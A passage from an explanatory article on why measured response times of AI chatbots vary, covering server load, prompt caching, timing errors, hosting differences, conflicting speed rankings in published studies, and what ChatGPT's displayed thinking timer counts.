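| A, quiet hour | 0.6 s | 0 s | 800 × 0.020 = 16 s | 16.6 s |
| A, busy hour | 0.6 s | 4 s | 800 × 0.035 = 28 s | 32.6 s |
| B, quiet hour | 0.6 s | 0 s | 1,000 × 0.020 = 20 s | 20.6 s |
| B, busy hour | 0.6 s | 4 s | 1,000 × 0.035 = 35 s | 39.6 s |

A is faster than B by 4 seconds in the quiet hour and by 7 seconds in the busy one. But a tester who times A in the busy hour and B in the quiet one will find B faster by 12 seconds.

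Of the 16 seconds added to A's response time in the busy hour, 4 come from the queue and 12 from slower generation. Measuring only the time to first token would show a rise from 0.6 to 4.6 seconds and miss the 12 seconds from slower generation.

A much milder slowdown could also reverse the ranking. Without any queue, A takes longer than B does in quiet hours once A's time per token exceeds 0.025 seconds, 25% above normal. How much commercial services vary has to be measured. Gaikwad (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking Methodology*, asks testers to run both systems at the same time if they use shared resources.

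### Errors on the tester's side

A stopwatch is accurate enough for long answers. NIST, the US institute for measurement standards, describes an experiment in which four people each repeated a stopwatch test ten times. Their average errors were usually below 0.1 seconds, but the worst error was more than 0.7 seconds. Following a visible clock instead of a sound gave similar results. A variation of 0.3 seconds is 3% of a 10-second wait and 0.5% of a one-minute wait.

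Hand timing can therefore separate 16.6 seconds from 20.6, but it can't reliably separate first words that appear after 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. Errors with a chatbot may be larger than in the experiment, because people can anticipate a regular time signal but not the end of an answer. Averaging repeated trials reduces the random error. For the least consistent person, the standard deviation would fall from 0.23 seconds for a single trial to about 0.05 seconds for an average of 20. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant lag, but the lag largely cancels out if the same person times both models.

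Inconsistent cues can cause much larger errors. The tester might stop timing when the first word appears, when the text stops moving or when the send button returns. In the example with 600 reasoning tokens, the first and last words are 4 seconds apart, so using a different cue for each product could create a measured difference of 4 seconds between two identical models. A screen recording lets the tester apply the same cue to every answer afterwards. At 30 frames per second, it shows when the cue appears to within about 0.03 seconds.

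Products also differ in whether they stream the answer (display it as the model generates it) or show it all at once. Suppose two models without hidden reasoning both take 16.6 seconds to answer, but only one product streams. Its first word appears after 0.6 seconds, while the other product shows nothing until the answer is complete. By time to first token, the streaming product looks almost 28 times as fast, although both finish at the same time. Streaming helps someone who reads the answer as it appears, but not someone who needs its last line.

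#### Scripts that notice the text too late

A script avoids human reaction time but can introduce its own delay. *Your LLM's time to first token might be measuring your HTTP client* describes a Python program that asked for incoming data in blocks of 8 kilobytes, so Python could wait to fill a block before handing over any text. In a test on a single computer, a server sent a short piece of text after 20 milliseconds and kept the connection open for another 180. A program that read the data as it arrived detected the text after 25 milliseconds, while one that waited for a full block detected it after 210.

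A longer answer can lengthen the delay. The test message was 67 bytes, so about 122 fit into 8 kilobytes. If model A sent each token in a message of that size, the script would detect the first word about 2.4 seconds late. Real messages are often larger, which would shorten the delay.

A script can also record times that are too short. The first data to arrive may be an empty message or hidden reasoning, which would make the measured time to first token shorter than the user's wait. If the connection breaks halfway through an answer, the script records a short response time for a failed trial, so it should check that the answer is complete before counting the time.

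#### Test programs that can't keep up

Companies test their servers with programs that send hundreds or thousands of requests per second. Many of these programs run as a single Python process, which can handle only one token at a time. They record when they process a token, not when it reaches the computer, so if tokens pile up inside the test program, the wait looks like a delay on the server.

Chandrasekar and Kramberger describe this with a standard formula from queueing theory. If $\lambda$ tokens arrive per second and the program needs a time $S$ to process each one, it is busy for a fraction $\rho = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[S]$ of the time, and the average wait is

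$$W = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Suppose a program receives 1,000 tokens per second at irregular intervals and takes the same time to process each one. At 0.5 milliseconds per token, the program is busy half the time and the average wait is 0.25 milliseconds. At 0.9 milliseconds per token, the average wait is 4 milliseconds, and at 0.99 it is 49. At 1.2 milliseconds per token, the program can't keep up. Every second brings 1.2 seconds of work, so after a minute it is 12 seconds behind.

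To measure the effect, the researchers connected several test programs to a simulated server that returned tokens without any added delay, so almost all the delay recorded came from the programs themselves. At a target of 1,000 requests per second, the single-process programs added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds, and two of them reached only 146 and 443 requests per second. Inference Perf, which spreads the work over several processes, added 0.63 milliseconds. The researchers present Inference Perf as their own solution, so they have an interest in the result, but the simulated server makes it hard to attribute the delay to anything except the test programs.

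This doesn't affect someone who times two chatbots by hand or sends one request at a time from a script. It matters more for published speed figures from heavy load tests. A weak computer reaches its limit sooner. On a small rented machine, a single-process program that was supposed to send 100 requests per second managed only 39.

### Why a repeated prompt can be faster

During prefill, the results the model stores for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server can reuse the stored results and process only the rest. This is called prompt caching. It shortens prefill, but the model still generates a new answer. Two prompts that begin with the same document and end with different questions can share most of the work, but not if the first word of the document is changed.

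Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that outsiders can detect caching from response times. In September and October 2024, they compared the times for repeated and new prompts at 17 API providers and found caching at eight. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated users, so one customer's request could be faster because a stranger had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

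Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much time caching saves. They gave four models research tasks with a 10,000-token system prompt. With the best cache setting for each model, the time to first token fell by 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o's cache also included the search results, which changed from task to task, the time to first token rose by 9%.

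Caching has little effect on the total time of a long answer, because it doesn't speed up generation. In the example with model A, cutting the initial 0.6 seconds by 31% would save about 0.2 seconds out of 16.6, or 1%. The effect is larger for short answers to questions about long documents.

Short questions sent through the API often can't benefit from caching. OpenAI requires a prompt of at least 1,024 tokens with GPT-5.6 and later models. The forum researcher's prompts could easily exceed this minimum, since an 8,000-word paper has more than 10,000 tokens. If the paper comes first in the prompt, the second rating could start sooner than the first. The ratings would still be independent, but their response times wouldn't be comparable.

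Spacing out the attempts doesn't always prevent this. OpenAI keeps cached prompts for 30 minutes by default with its newer models, while Microsoft's *Prompt caching* gives a default of 24 hours for the newer OpenAI models on its own service. If an attempt is repeated at the same hour the next day, the prompt may or may not still be in the cache.

Lumer and colleagues put a unique string at the start of every prompt to get a baseline without caching. A tester can do the same, as long as both models get the string. API responses can also report how many tokens came from the cache, and the tester can record this number with each response time. In a chat product, a unique string at the start of the message prevents reuse of the text after it, but the system prompt comes before the string and can still be reused.

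## Why measured response times differ between hours, servers and studies

In the invented comparison of models A and B, a busy hour made the faster model look slower. Measured response times of real services can change by that much or far more, even when the tester sends the same request each time.

### The same request, hour after hour

Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, called models from several companies once an hour for five days in July 2025. From a machine in Wisconsin, they sent every model the same request for a story, capping the output at 512 tokens and setting the temperature to zero. Differences in a model's response times from one call to the next therefore had little to do with the question or the length of the answer.

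Llama 3.1 405B had the widest range when run on the servers of Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models. Its fastest answer took 6.5 seconds and its slowest 449.9 seconds, about 69 times as long. The service must have caused almost all of the extra seven minutes. Bian and colleagues suggest that requests queued because of a shortage of processors, or that other activity in the data centre interfered with them, but they couldn't observe either from outside.

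The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is a better guide to an ordinary hour than the factor of 69, which compares one model's fastest call with its slowest. It was 3.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36.8% for GPT-4o and 135.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini's times barely changed over five days, so large swings aren't inevitable, and a tester can't apply one margin of error to every service.

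GPT-4o's variation is already large enough to make a casual comparison misleading. If its response times followed a normal distribution, two single calls at random hours would differ by more than 35% of the average about half the time. A tester who made one call on Monday and another on Tuesday could easily mistake GPT-4o for two different models.

The time of testing also affected rankings. On 24 July, Llama 3.1 405B answered faster than Llama 3.1 70B, although it has almost six times as many weights and needs far more computing for each token.

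Bian and colleagues also sent the requests from South Carolina and Utah. For Llama 3.1 70B, the coefficient of variation was 42.6% in South Carolina, 106.4% in Utah and 135.2% in Wisconsin. One or two very slow answers can change this figure greatly, so the results don't prove that South Carolina gets a steadier service. But the variation at the other two sites makes it unlikely that a faulty connection in Wisconsin explains the whole problem.

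*Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that response times follow a weekly rhythm. The researchers had AI agents search simulated particle collisions for signs of a new particle, and ran the same task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. The API responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, while the quality of the analyses stayed about the same. Five days are too few, however, to tell a daily rhythm from chance.

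This evidence covers only one weekend, and the researchers didn't measure load. An agent also chooses its own steps, so the requests varied between runs, unlike those in the hourly test.

Records of demand make the explanation plausible. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed requests that passed through AI Ping, a Chinese service that forwards them to different hosts. Requests were fewest between 6 and 8 in the morning and most frequent between 3 and 4 in the afternoon, and weekdays had sharper peaks than weekends. These figures don't show how long people waited. Demand may also vary much less over the day for a company with customers on several continents.

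### Paying for a shorter wait

Customers can pay to avoid some of the delay. OpenAI's priority processing, introduced in 2025, handles API requests faster for a higher price. When Bian and colleagues tested it over three days that September, GPT-4o's average response time was 9.39 seconds without priority and 5.08 seconds with it. Response times also varied less with priority, as the standard deviation fell from about 2.4 to 0.8 seconds and the coefficient of variation from 26.1% to 15.9%.

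Two testers could measure response times for GPT-4o that differ by more than four seconds if only one of them had priority. The faster tiers that OpenAI now sells for GPT-5.6 Sol allow much larger gaps. Suppose a competitor's model takes 20 seconds and GPT-5.6 Sol takes 30 on the standard tier. If the Fast tier ran at its full 2.5 times the standard speed for the whole response, GPT-5.6 Sol would take 12 seconds and be the faster model. A speed ranking that doesn't state the tier therefore omits a factor that can change the order.

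Together AI's customers can also rent a machine that handles only their own requests, paying by the minute whether they use it or not. Bian and colleagues found that response times varied less on these machines than on shared ones, which suggests that other customers' requests caused part of the variation on the shared service.

### One model on many servers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can host it. Li and colleagues counted 23 hosts for DeepSeek-V3/R1 in the last quarter of 2025. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price, but their speeds varied much more. The developer's own service wasn't always the fastest.

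AI Ping used these differences to route about a million DeepSeek-V3.2 requests among hosts. The average generation speed was about 90% higher than with the developer's service alone. Li and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping, so they have an interest in this result. They calculated the gain by comparing records, without assigning requests to hosts at random.

Very slow answers were also concentrated at certain hosts. Some hosts served more than a million requests and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them, while others were slow on almost 5% with less traffic. The study doesn't publish its threshold for "slow", so nobody else can reproduce these percentages. Several models also started answering sooner at the end of the quarter than in the first week after a host listed them, probably because the hosts had improved their setups. A speed test from a model's launch week may therefore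 soon make the model look slower than it is.

A faster host may be running a slightly different model. Hosts can store the weights with fewer digits, which speeds up the model but can change its answers. Li and colleagues didn't verify that every host used the original weights. A tester who takes the speed from one host and the accuracy from another could report a combination that no host offers.

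The risk is greater with gateways, which resell access to many companies' models through a single API. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o's answers to the same questions through OpenAI's API and through ten anonymous gateways. The researchers trained a program to recognise each model from the form and correctness of its answers. It identified 98% of the answers from OpenAI's API as GPT-4o's, but only 47% of those from one gateway. That gateway may have been passing some requests to another model.

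The same gateway had the most variable response times, with a coefficient of variation of 1.10 on maths questions, compared with 0.63 for OpenAI. Results from the other gateways don't support treating variable times as a sign of a substituted model. One had a coefficient of 0.92, although the program recognised 93% of its answers. Another had 0.68, close to OpenAI's figure, but only 62% of its answers were recognised. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the cause can't be identified from response times. Their times include retries after errors, so a gateway that often fails looks slow.

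The published times also show patterns that independent measurements would hardly ever produce. On the maths questions, the slowest answer took between 45 and 46 times as long as the fastest at OpenAI and at all ten gateways, even though the coefficients of variation differ more than fourfold. On the geography questions, OpenAI and three gateways have the same fastest and slowest times, to the hundredth of a second. Until someone explains these patterns, the times are poor evidence of how much gateways vary. The recognition results don't depend on the times, because they come from a separate analysis of the answers.

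### Chatbot comparisons with conflicting rankings

Many comparisons of chatbots, especially in medicine, report speed alongside accuracy. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 70 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). *Performance of large language models* (Kafagi, Atassi and Kafagi, 2026) tested four chatbots on 240 questions modelled on a British examination for urologists. *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling* (Fei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on 35 questions that patients might have about thyroid eye disease. Outside medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions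 in Persian and English.

| Study | Access and settings | Answer requested | What was timed | Fastest to slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soubh and colleagues | Chatbots' own websites, default settings, "Think Deeper" on in Copilot; July–August 2025 | Detailed analysis, then nine short answers | Until the first word; median | Copilot 3 s, ChatGPT-4 5 s, Claude Sonnet 4 24 s, Claude Opus 4.1 30 s, Gemini 2.5 36 s, ChatGPT-5 276 s |
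| Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad | All through Perplexity, reasoning on; October 2025 | Option number only | Until the answer was complete; median | Grok 4 32.0 s, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.4 s, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.3 s, GPT-5 57.8 s |
| Fei and colleagues | Chatbots' own websites, highest reasoning setting; December 2025 | Full advice in Chinese | Until the answer was complete; mean | Gemini 3 Pro 32.5 s, Qwen3-Max 43.1 s, ChatGPT-5.2 52.7 s, DeepSeek-V3.1 55.5 s, Doubao 63.3 s |
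| Kafagi and colleagues | Chatbots' own apps or websites, memory and internet access off; published May 2026 | One letter | All 240 questions together; mean of five runs | Gemini 3 Pro 59.2 s, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64.6 s, Grok 4.1 76.4 s, GPT-5.2 187.6 s |

Gemini is the fastest model in two of the studies, second fastest in one and fifth out of six in another. Claude is faster than Gemini on the electrocardiograms but not on the urology questions. OpenAI's newest model is the slowest in three studies and ranks in the middle in the fourth, while its older ChatGPT-4 is the second fastest on the electrocardiograms.

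Server load may have contributed to these conflicts. But the versions, settings, questions and timing methods also differ, and any of them could change the order, so we can't tell from the conflicts how much load mattered.

The most important difference is probably when the timing stops. Soubh and colleagues stopped at the first word, and their prompt asked for an analysis of each part of the electrocardiogram before the nine answers. A chatbot that writes this analysis as visible text can start within seconds but keep the user waiting for the conclusions. One that first works through the image without showing any text starts late but may have little left to do. Copilot's 3 seconds and ChatGPT-5's 276 seconds may therefore measure different parts of the work.

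Answer length affects response time when the timing runs until the answer is complete. In the thyroid study, longer answers tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.53 between word count and response time. Doubao wrote the longest answers and was the slowest. However, ChatGPT-5.2 wrote the shortest and was only the third fastest, perhaps because it spent more time on hidden reasoning. Bian and colleagues saw a similar effect on four maths questions, where QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, generated tokens faster than Qwen2.5-72B but took longer to answer because it generated many more of them.

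Which model is fastest can depend on the type of question, even within a single study. On the text-only engineering questions, Grok 4 was the fastest, with a median of 17.4 seconds, compared with 41.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On questions with a circuit diagram or another figure, Grok 4 was the slowest at 133.6 seconds and Claude the fastest at 66.5. About 40% of the questions had a figure. A different mix of questions could have changed the ranking, even with the same models and conditions.

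The urology times also have problems. They work out at 0.25 to 0.78 seconds per question, which Kafagi and colleagues describe as the time from submitting each question to receiving its letter. That is remarkably quick for a consumer chatbot, since even Copilot needed about 3 seconds to begin its answers about the electrocardiograms. They also report that every model finished in under three minutes, but GPT-5.2 averaged 187.6 seconds.

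Even if these times are accurate, they don't support a full ranking. Gemini was 5.4 seconds faster than Claude on average, but Claude's times had a standard deviation of 31.7 seconds across only five runs. Kafagi and colleagues nevertheless call Gemini the "most efficient performer", while listing server load among the study's limitations.

Choices about what to record can hide delays or create them. Fei and colleagues repeated a measurement when the page froze or the connection dropped. This removes faults unrelated to the model, but users experience those faults too, and a frozen page may mean the service is overloaded.

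In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026) recorded zero seconds for answers about complications of wisdom-tooth surgery that appeared too fast to time with a stopwatch. These zeros lower the average response time of any chatbot with many such answers, so the researchers also repeated the analysis without the affected questions.

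Their study controlled for time of day better than most. On 11 March 2026, starting at about 7 a.m. in Türkiye, they put each question to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Copilot in turn, using the same computer and connection. Slow changes in the connection would have affected all four chatbots about equally. But the order never changed, so Copilot was always last.

One company can also be busy at a moment when another is quiet. Seven in the morning in Türkiye was noon in Beijing and midnight in New York. If DeepSeek's users are mostly in China, it may have faced its daytime load while an American service was past its evening peak. Testing at the same moment shows what a user in Türkiye would get then, but it doesn't ensure that the companies are under the same load.

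Sometimes it isn't certain which model a study timed. Soubh and colleagues also tested Grok 4 through Perplexity, a service that lets users choose among several companies' models. They dropped the results after Perplexity disclosed a fault that had sent some questions meant for Grok 4 to ChatGPT-4 without the user's knowledge. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad used Perplexity for all four of their models in October 2025. Their results show no sign of the same fault, but the interface didn't show the exact model versions, so they couldn't check.

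Server load is unlikely to explain the largest gap in the table. ChatGPT-5's median response time on the electrocardiograms was 92 times Copilot's, and the middle half of its times ran from 110 to 407 seconds, compared with 2 to 4 for Copilot. Load would have had to slow ChatGPT-5 enormously on most of the 70 images, and long hidden reasoning is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT-5's last place is therefore believable for that version with those settings. The gap between Gemini and Claude in the urology study is small enough that ordinary variation could explain all of it.

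### Why a tiny p-value doesn't settle the matter

The electrocardiogram, thyroid and engineering studies all report speed differences with a p-value below 0.001. If the models had the same response times and the test's assumptions held, differences this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The test accounts only for chance variation between questions, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of chance variation.

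All three studies used the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each question and checks whether the same ones keep ranking first or last. If one company's servers are overloaded for a whole morning, its model will come last on almost every question, and the test will give a highly significant result. That result is correct, because the service was slower that morning, but it doesn't show whether the service would be slower on another day.

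A simple calculation shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a tester times each of two models in one session, and the sessions take place at different times. Each session has its own conditions, which shift all of that model's times up or down together by an amount with standard deviation $\tau$. Individual answers also vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ questions, the difference between the two average times has the variance

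$$2\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

Asking more questions shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. An ordinary significance test accounts only for how much the times vary within sessions, so it treats the second term as the whole variance.

In this invented example, both models take 30 seconds on average, with $\tau = 5$ seconds and $\sigma = 8$ seconds. This $\tau$ is a sixth of the average, which is small compared with the variation that Bian and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. The table shows how often a test comparing the averages would find a "highly significant" difference between these equally fast models.

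| Questions per model | Standard error according to the test | Actual standard error | Comparisons with p below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 s | 7.9 s | 14% |
| 100 | 1.1 s | 7.2 s | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 s | 7.1 s | 87% |

Asking more questions in the same two sessions makes the false result more likely. With 1,000 questions, the tester measures the conditions of those sessions very precisely and mistakes the difference between them for a difference between the models. Spreading 100 questions over ten sessions with independent conditions would reduce the actual standard error from 7.2 to 2.5 seconds. Accuracy tests have the same problem when the questions are asked in one chat, because the answers then share a context, just as response times within a session share a server's conditions.

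Alternating between the models doesn't completely remove this problem, because each company's servers have their own load.

The engineering study shows that a very large test can contain few separate sessions. Each model answered 866 times but in only two passes, because the script worked through all 433 questions with one model in one language before starting the next pass. At average times of 58 to 78 seconds per answer, a pass takes roughly seven to nine hours, so the models may have run at different times of day. The study calculated its p-value as if the results were 866 matched comparisons, although the matched answers may have come from different hours or days.

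### When the times fall from one session to the next

Repeating the sessions helps only if the tester interprets a trend correctly. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot the same 50 questions in three sessions, and the average response time falls from 40 seconds to 30 and then to 24. Chatting doesn't change the model, so the times must have fallen for some reason other than the chatbot learning the material.

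The servers may have become less busy, especially if the first session was in the afternoon and the last in the evening. Even if conditions varied at random, three sessions with different averages would fall in this order one time in six.

Stored context could also produce the trend, for example if the product saved a new note that the user wants brief answers. Of the explanations listed, this is the closest to learning, but the change is in the product's memory, and the speed would return to normal in a clean account. Prompt caching is another possibility, but it could hardly save 16 seconds on short questions.

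Between sessions, the company may have changed the model, its default effort or the routing. The tester may also have become quicker with the stopwatch, but that would not explain a difference of 16 seconds.

Some of these explanations can be checked. If answers became shorter as response times fell, stored context or a changed model is a more likely cause than a quieter server. If answers stayed the same length, lower server load becomes more likely, although a reasoning model may also have used fewer hidden tokens. Timing a second account with memory off in the same sessions would also help. If its response times fell just as much, the cause would be the service rather than anything stored about the user.

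### The delay is real, whatever its cause

Researchers who publish such times can reply that users experience the whole delay. A doctor who waits more than four minutes for the first word about an electrocardiogram is not helped by knowing that the servers were busy. On this view, removing the effects of load would produce a cleaner number, but it would not match the delay users experience.

For someone choosing a chatbot, the response time of the real product matters more than the speed of the model on an idle machine. Fei and colleagues take this position when they describe their times as what users perceive, and so do Karaca and colleagues, who use the term "externally observable response latency".

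Response times from a single test can describe the delays that occurred in it, but they aren't enough to predict the delays for a reader who has a different subscription plan, lives in another country and will use the chatbot next month. Predicting those delays requires measurements from many hours and days.

The best way to reduce a delay also depends on its cause. If long reasoning makes a chatbot slow, the user can choose a lower effort setting. If a queue makes it slow, a developer can pay for priority, as the GPT-4o measurements show, or run the work at night. Switching to another company's model might be unnecessary in either case. Readers cannot choose between these remedies if they are told only that one model is slower than another.

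### Wording that fits the measurement

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad explain clearly that their times compare the four configurations "as experienced through this interface, not intrinsic inference speed". The times include queueing, any web searches, network delays and the generation of the answer. Web searches alone can add a lot of time. When Bian and colleagues timed an agent that reads websites, fetching and processing a page took a median of about 6 seconds.

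They also show that the winner depends on the statistic. By the median, Grok 4 was the fastest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third. By the mean, Claude was the fastest and Grok 4 third:

| Model | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 32.0 s | 76.0 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.4 s | 62.8 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.3 s | 57.6 s |
| GPT-5 | 57.8 s | 77.5 s |

Grok 4 answered half the questions within 32 seconds, but a quarter took more than 130 seconds and the slowest took 508. These long waits raise the mean but not the median. The median is more useful to someone who asks an occasional question from this set, and they would usually get an answer sooner from Grok 4 than from Claude. Running all 866 prompts one after another depends on the mean, and would take about 14 hours with Claude and 18 with Grok 4.

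The other studies' findings can be worded in the same way. For the urology examination, "Gemini 3 Pro was the most efficient model" could become "Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar average times over five runs, and GPT-5.2 took about three times as long". The electrocardiogram finding could become "In July and August 2025, ChatGPT-5 on its default settings took a median of 276 seconds to begin its answer, and Copilot took 3 seconds". This wording gives the test dates and shows that timing stopped at the first word, so readers won't mistake the result for the time to a finished interpretation.

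## Reasoning times that the product displays or the model states

Some chat products show a reasoning time beside an answer, such as "Thought for 40 seconds". This can look like a better measure of the model's work than the response time, because it excludes the time spent writing the answer. A tester can copy the displayed figure, time the visible reasoning phase by hand, or ask the model how long it took, but these methods measure different things.

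| Reasoning time | Who measures it | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | The product | Undocumented in ChatGPT | Undocumented in ChatGPT, apparently when the reasoning ends |
| Hand-timed | The tester | Usually when the tester sends the prompt | When the answer starts to appear |
| Stated | Nobody, unless the model can read a clock | No clock | No clock |

Suppose a request waits 5 seconds in a queue, and the model then reasons for 30 seconds before it starts writing its answer. A display that counts only the reasoning would show 30 seconds. A tester who used a stopwatch to time the wait until the answer began would record 35. The model, if asked afterwards, might write "about 8 seconds". If the tester reports any of these as "reasoning time" without saying where it came from, readers can't interpret it.

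### What ChatGPT's timer seems to count

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the available thinking levels but doesn't define the timer, so most of the evidence comes from users who have examined their own data.

ChatGPT users can download their chat history. *Data Models*, the documentation for a program that converts these files, lists an item called "reasoning_recap", which holds the text "Thought for" and a number of seconds. Another free program, *chatgpt-to-markdown*, collects the thinking times from a whole history and shows their total and distribution, so a tester doesn't have to copy each time off the screen. But ChatGPT keeps temporary chats out of the history, so they may be missing from the download. For tests in temporary chats, it is safer to note the displayed times during the test.

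In August 2026, a user published more detailed records on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT-5.6 High execution regression*. For one answer, a field called "finished_duration_sec" contained 1,550, which matches the displayed "Worked for 25m 50s". For another, the field contained 1,564, but the connection to the server stayed open for about 61 seconds longer and then closed normally. This suggests that the clock stops when the reasoning ends, before the answer is finished. The user gives the end of the connection as 27 minutes and 8.4 seconds. If that counts from the start of the request, about 3.5 seconds are unaccounted for, which could be a delay before the clock started.

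One displayed time can also cover more than one exchange. The same user found an answer with a displayed time of 46 minutes and 18 seconds, but its records contained two separate requests.

The displayed time may also leave out part of the reasoning. In *GPT-5 reasoning time vs response time*, a developer describes a request in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models. The playground showed "Thought for 32 seconds", but the whole response took 84 seconds. The model had generated 3,584 reasoning tokens and only 10 answer tokens, so writing the answer can't explain the other 52 seconds.

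The developer suspected a queue. Another user replied that the timer starts only when the page has something to show. The model has to generate some reasoning before another program can write the summary that users see. If this explanation is right, the model was already reasoning during much of the 52 seconds.

The model generated 112 tokens per second if it did all its reasoning in the displayed 32 seconds, or 43 if it reasoned for the full 84 seconds. Both speeds are plausible, so the token count doesn't show how long the model reasoned. Nobody from OpenAI confirmed either explanation, and ChatGPT's timer may work differently from the playground's.

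A displayed time can also reflect a limit on how long the product lets the model work. The user who published the records had seven long answers with durations between 1,541 and 1,564 seconds (about 26 minutes), though five came from the same conversation and so aren't independent. An earlier answer on the same account, with the same model name and effort setting, had run for 6,146 seconds (about 102 minutes). Another user asked ChatGPT to keep working for at least 30 minutes, and it stopped after 26 minutes and 24 seconds.

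These users suspect a limit of about 26 minutes, but found no OpenAI page that mentions one. In at least one of the cases that took 1,564 seconds, the model stopped after checking 1,075 of the 1,200 required web pages. A tester should mark such an answer as cut off, because the displayed time doesn't measure how long the full task would have taken.

### Server speed and web searches

Even a perfectly defined timer would partly measure the server's speed, because a busy server takes longer to generate the same reasoning tokens. The timer may also run during tool use. At 0.02 seconds per token, 2,000 reasoning tokens would take 40 seconds. If the server slows to 0.035 seconds per token during a busy hour, they would take 70 seconds. Three web searches of 5 seconds each would bring the total to 85 seconds before the model reads the results. The product could therefore show "Thought for 40 seconds"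 one day and "Thought for 85 seconds" the next for almost the same reasoning.

The speed of the service can change how models rank on timed tasks. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tested models on interactive tasks in which they had to act before time ran out. At high reasoning effort, GPT-Realtime-2 ranked third of six models when time was measured in actual seconds, but fifth when each token counted as the same fixed amount of time for every model.

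ChatGPT's timer seems to include at least some tool use. The user with the 26-minute answers had asked the model to open hundreds of web pages, and the display read "Worked for" instead of "Thought for". *How long can I make ChatGPT think?* reports an earlier example, in which the three longest thinking times in a ChatGPT history ranged from 6 minutes and 1 second to 6 minutes and 50 seconds. All three came from roughly the same conversation, where the task was to unzip two months of vehicle data, look for surprising patterns and check them. The model must have run code to do this, so some of the "thinking" time may have been spent waiting for programs to finish.

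In *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning*, Qi, Abhyankar and Zhang (2025) ran ten research tasks, five long and five short, on GPT-5, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and an open research agent from LangChain. They timed the reasoning, the web searches and the writing of the answer separately. Web search took 73% of GPT-5's total time on average and 50% of the LangChain agent's. In some cases it took as much as 91%.

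Searches account for 73% of GPT-5's average response time, so making them twice as fast would shorten the average response by about 36%, compared with less than 14% for making everything else twice as fast. A tester who compares two research tools by their total times may therefore learn more about their search systems than about their models.

The study is small, and its tasks came from a benchmark for web research, so the 73% doesn't apply to ordinary questions. That figure is also a share of the total time, and the share of a displayed reasoning time could be higher or lower. But the study shows that a tester needs to record whether web search was on. In *GPT-5 Responses API*, on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported requests that took more than 40 minutes with GPT-5's built-in web search, and considered trying a different search service to see whether it was faster. Switching services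 could change the time greatly even if the model stayed the same.

### Thinking levels that change under the same name

Users of ChatGPT can choose how long a model thinks, but OpenAI sometimes changes what the choices mean. In early 2026, OpenAI adjusted three levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking within four weeks, and described the changes in its release notes on 4 February:

| Date | Light | Standard | Extended |
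|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Shortened | Shortened | Shortened by mistake |
| 3 February | No change | Shortened slightly | No change |
| 4 February | No change | No change | Restored |

OpenAI explained that users preferred faster answers. A tester who used Standard on 5 January, 20 January and 5 February would have got three different amounts of thinking under the same label. With Extended, the amount would have been the same in the first and last tests but different in the middle one. Someone who saw the times fall in mid-January could easily have concluded that the servers had become faster or the questions easier for the model.

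OpenAI adds that it periodically adjusts the default thinking time and tunes each model separately. It warns that thinking time is "not directly comparable across different models", which is a strong reason not to rank even two OpenAI models by their displayed times.

A new menu can also change the default. When OpenAI introduced the choice between Standard and Extended in September 2025, it made Standard the default, according to TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers*. The default had been Extended, so Plus users who didn't change the new setting got less thinking than before.

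The names have since changed. As of October 2026, Medium means standard thinking and High means extended thinking, followed by Extra High and Pro. Users on the Plus plan can't choose Extra High. When GPT-6 arrived, ChatGPT moved anyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model at the same effort level, so "Latest, High" referred to different models before and after. On the $200 plan, users who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro continue with GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which could shorten the displayed times partway through a test.

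### Hand-timed reasoning in the Single-File Test

Testers who time the reasoning phase themselves can at least apply the same definition to every product. *The Single-File Test* (Cabezas Palacios, 2026) did this for 68 small web applications, such as games and simulations. Between 10 December 2025 and 4 February 2026, Cabezas Palacios sent 17 prompts to four model families and counted the first result from each as final. Timing ran from sending the prompt until the reasoning display ended and the answer began. A program recorded the seconds, but a person watching the screen had to start and stop it.

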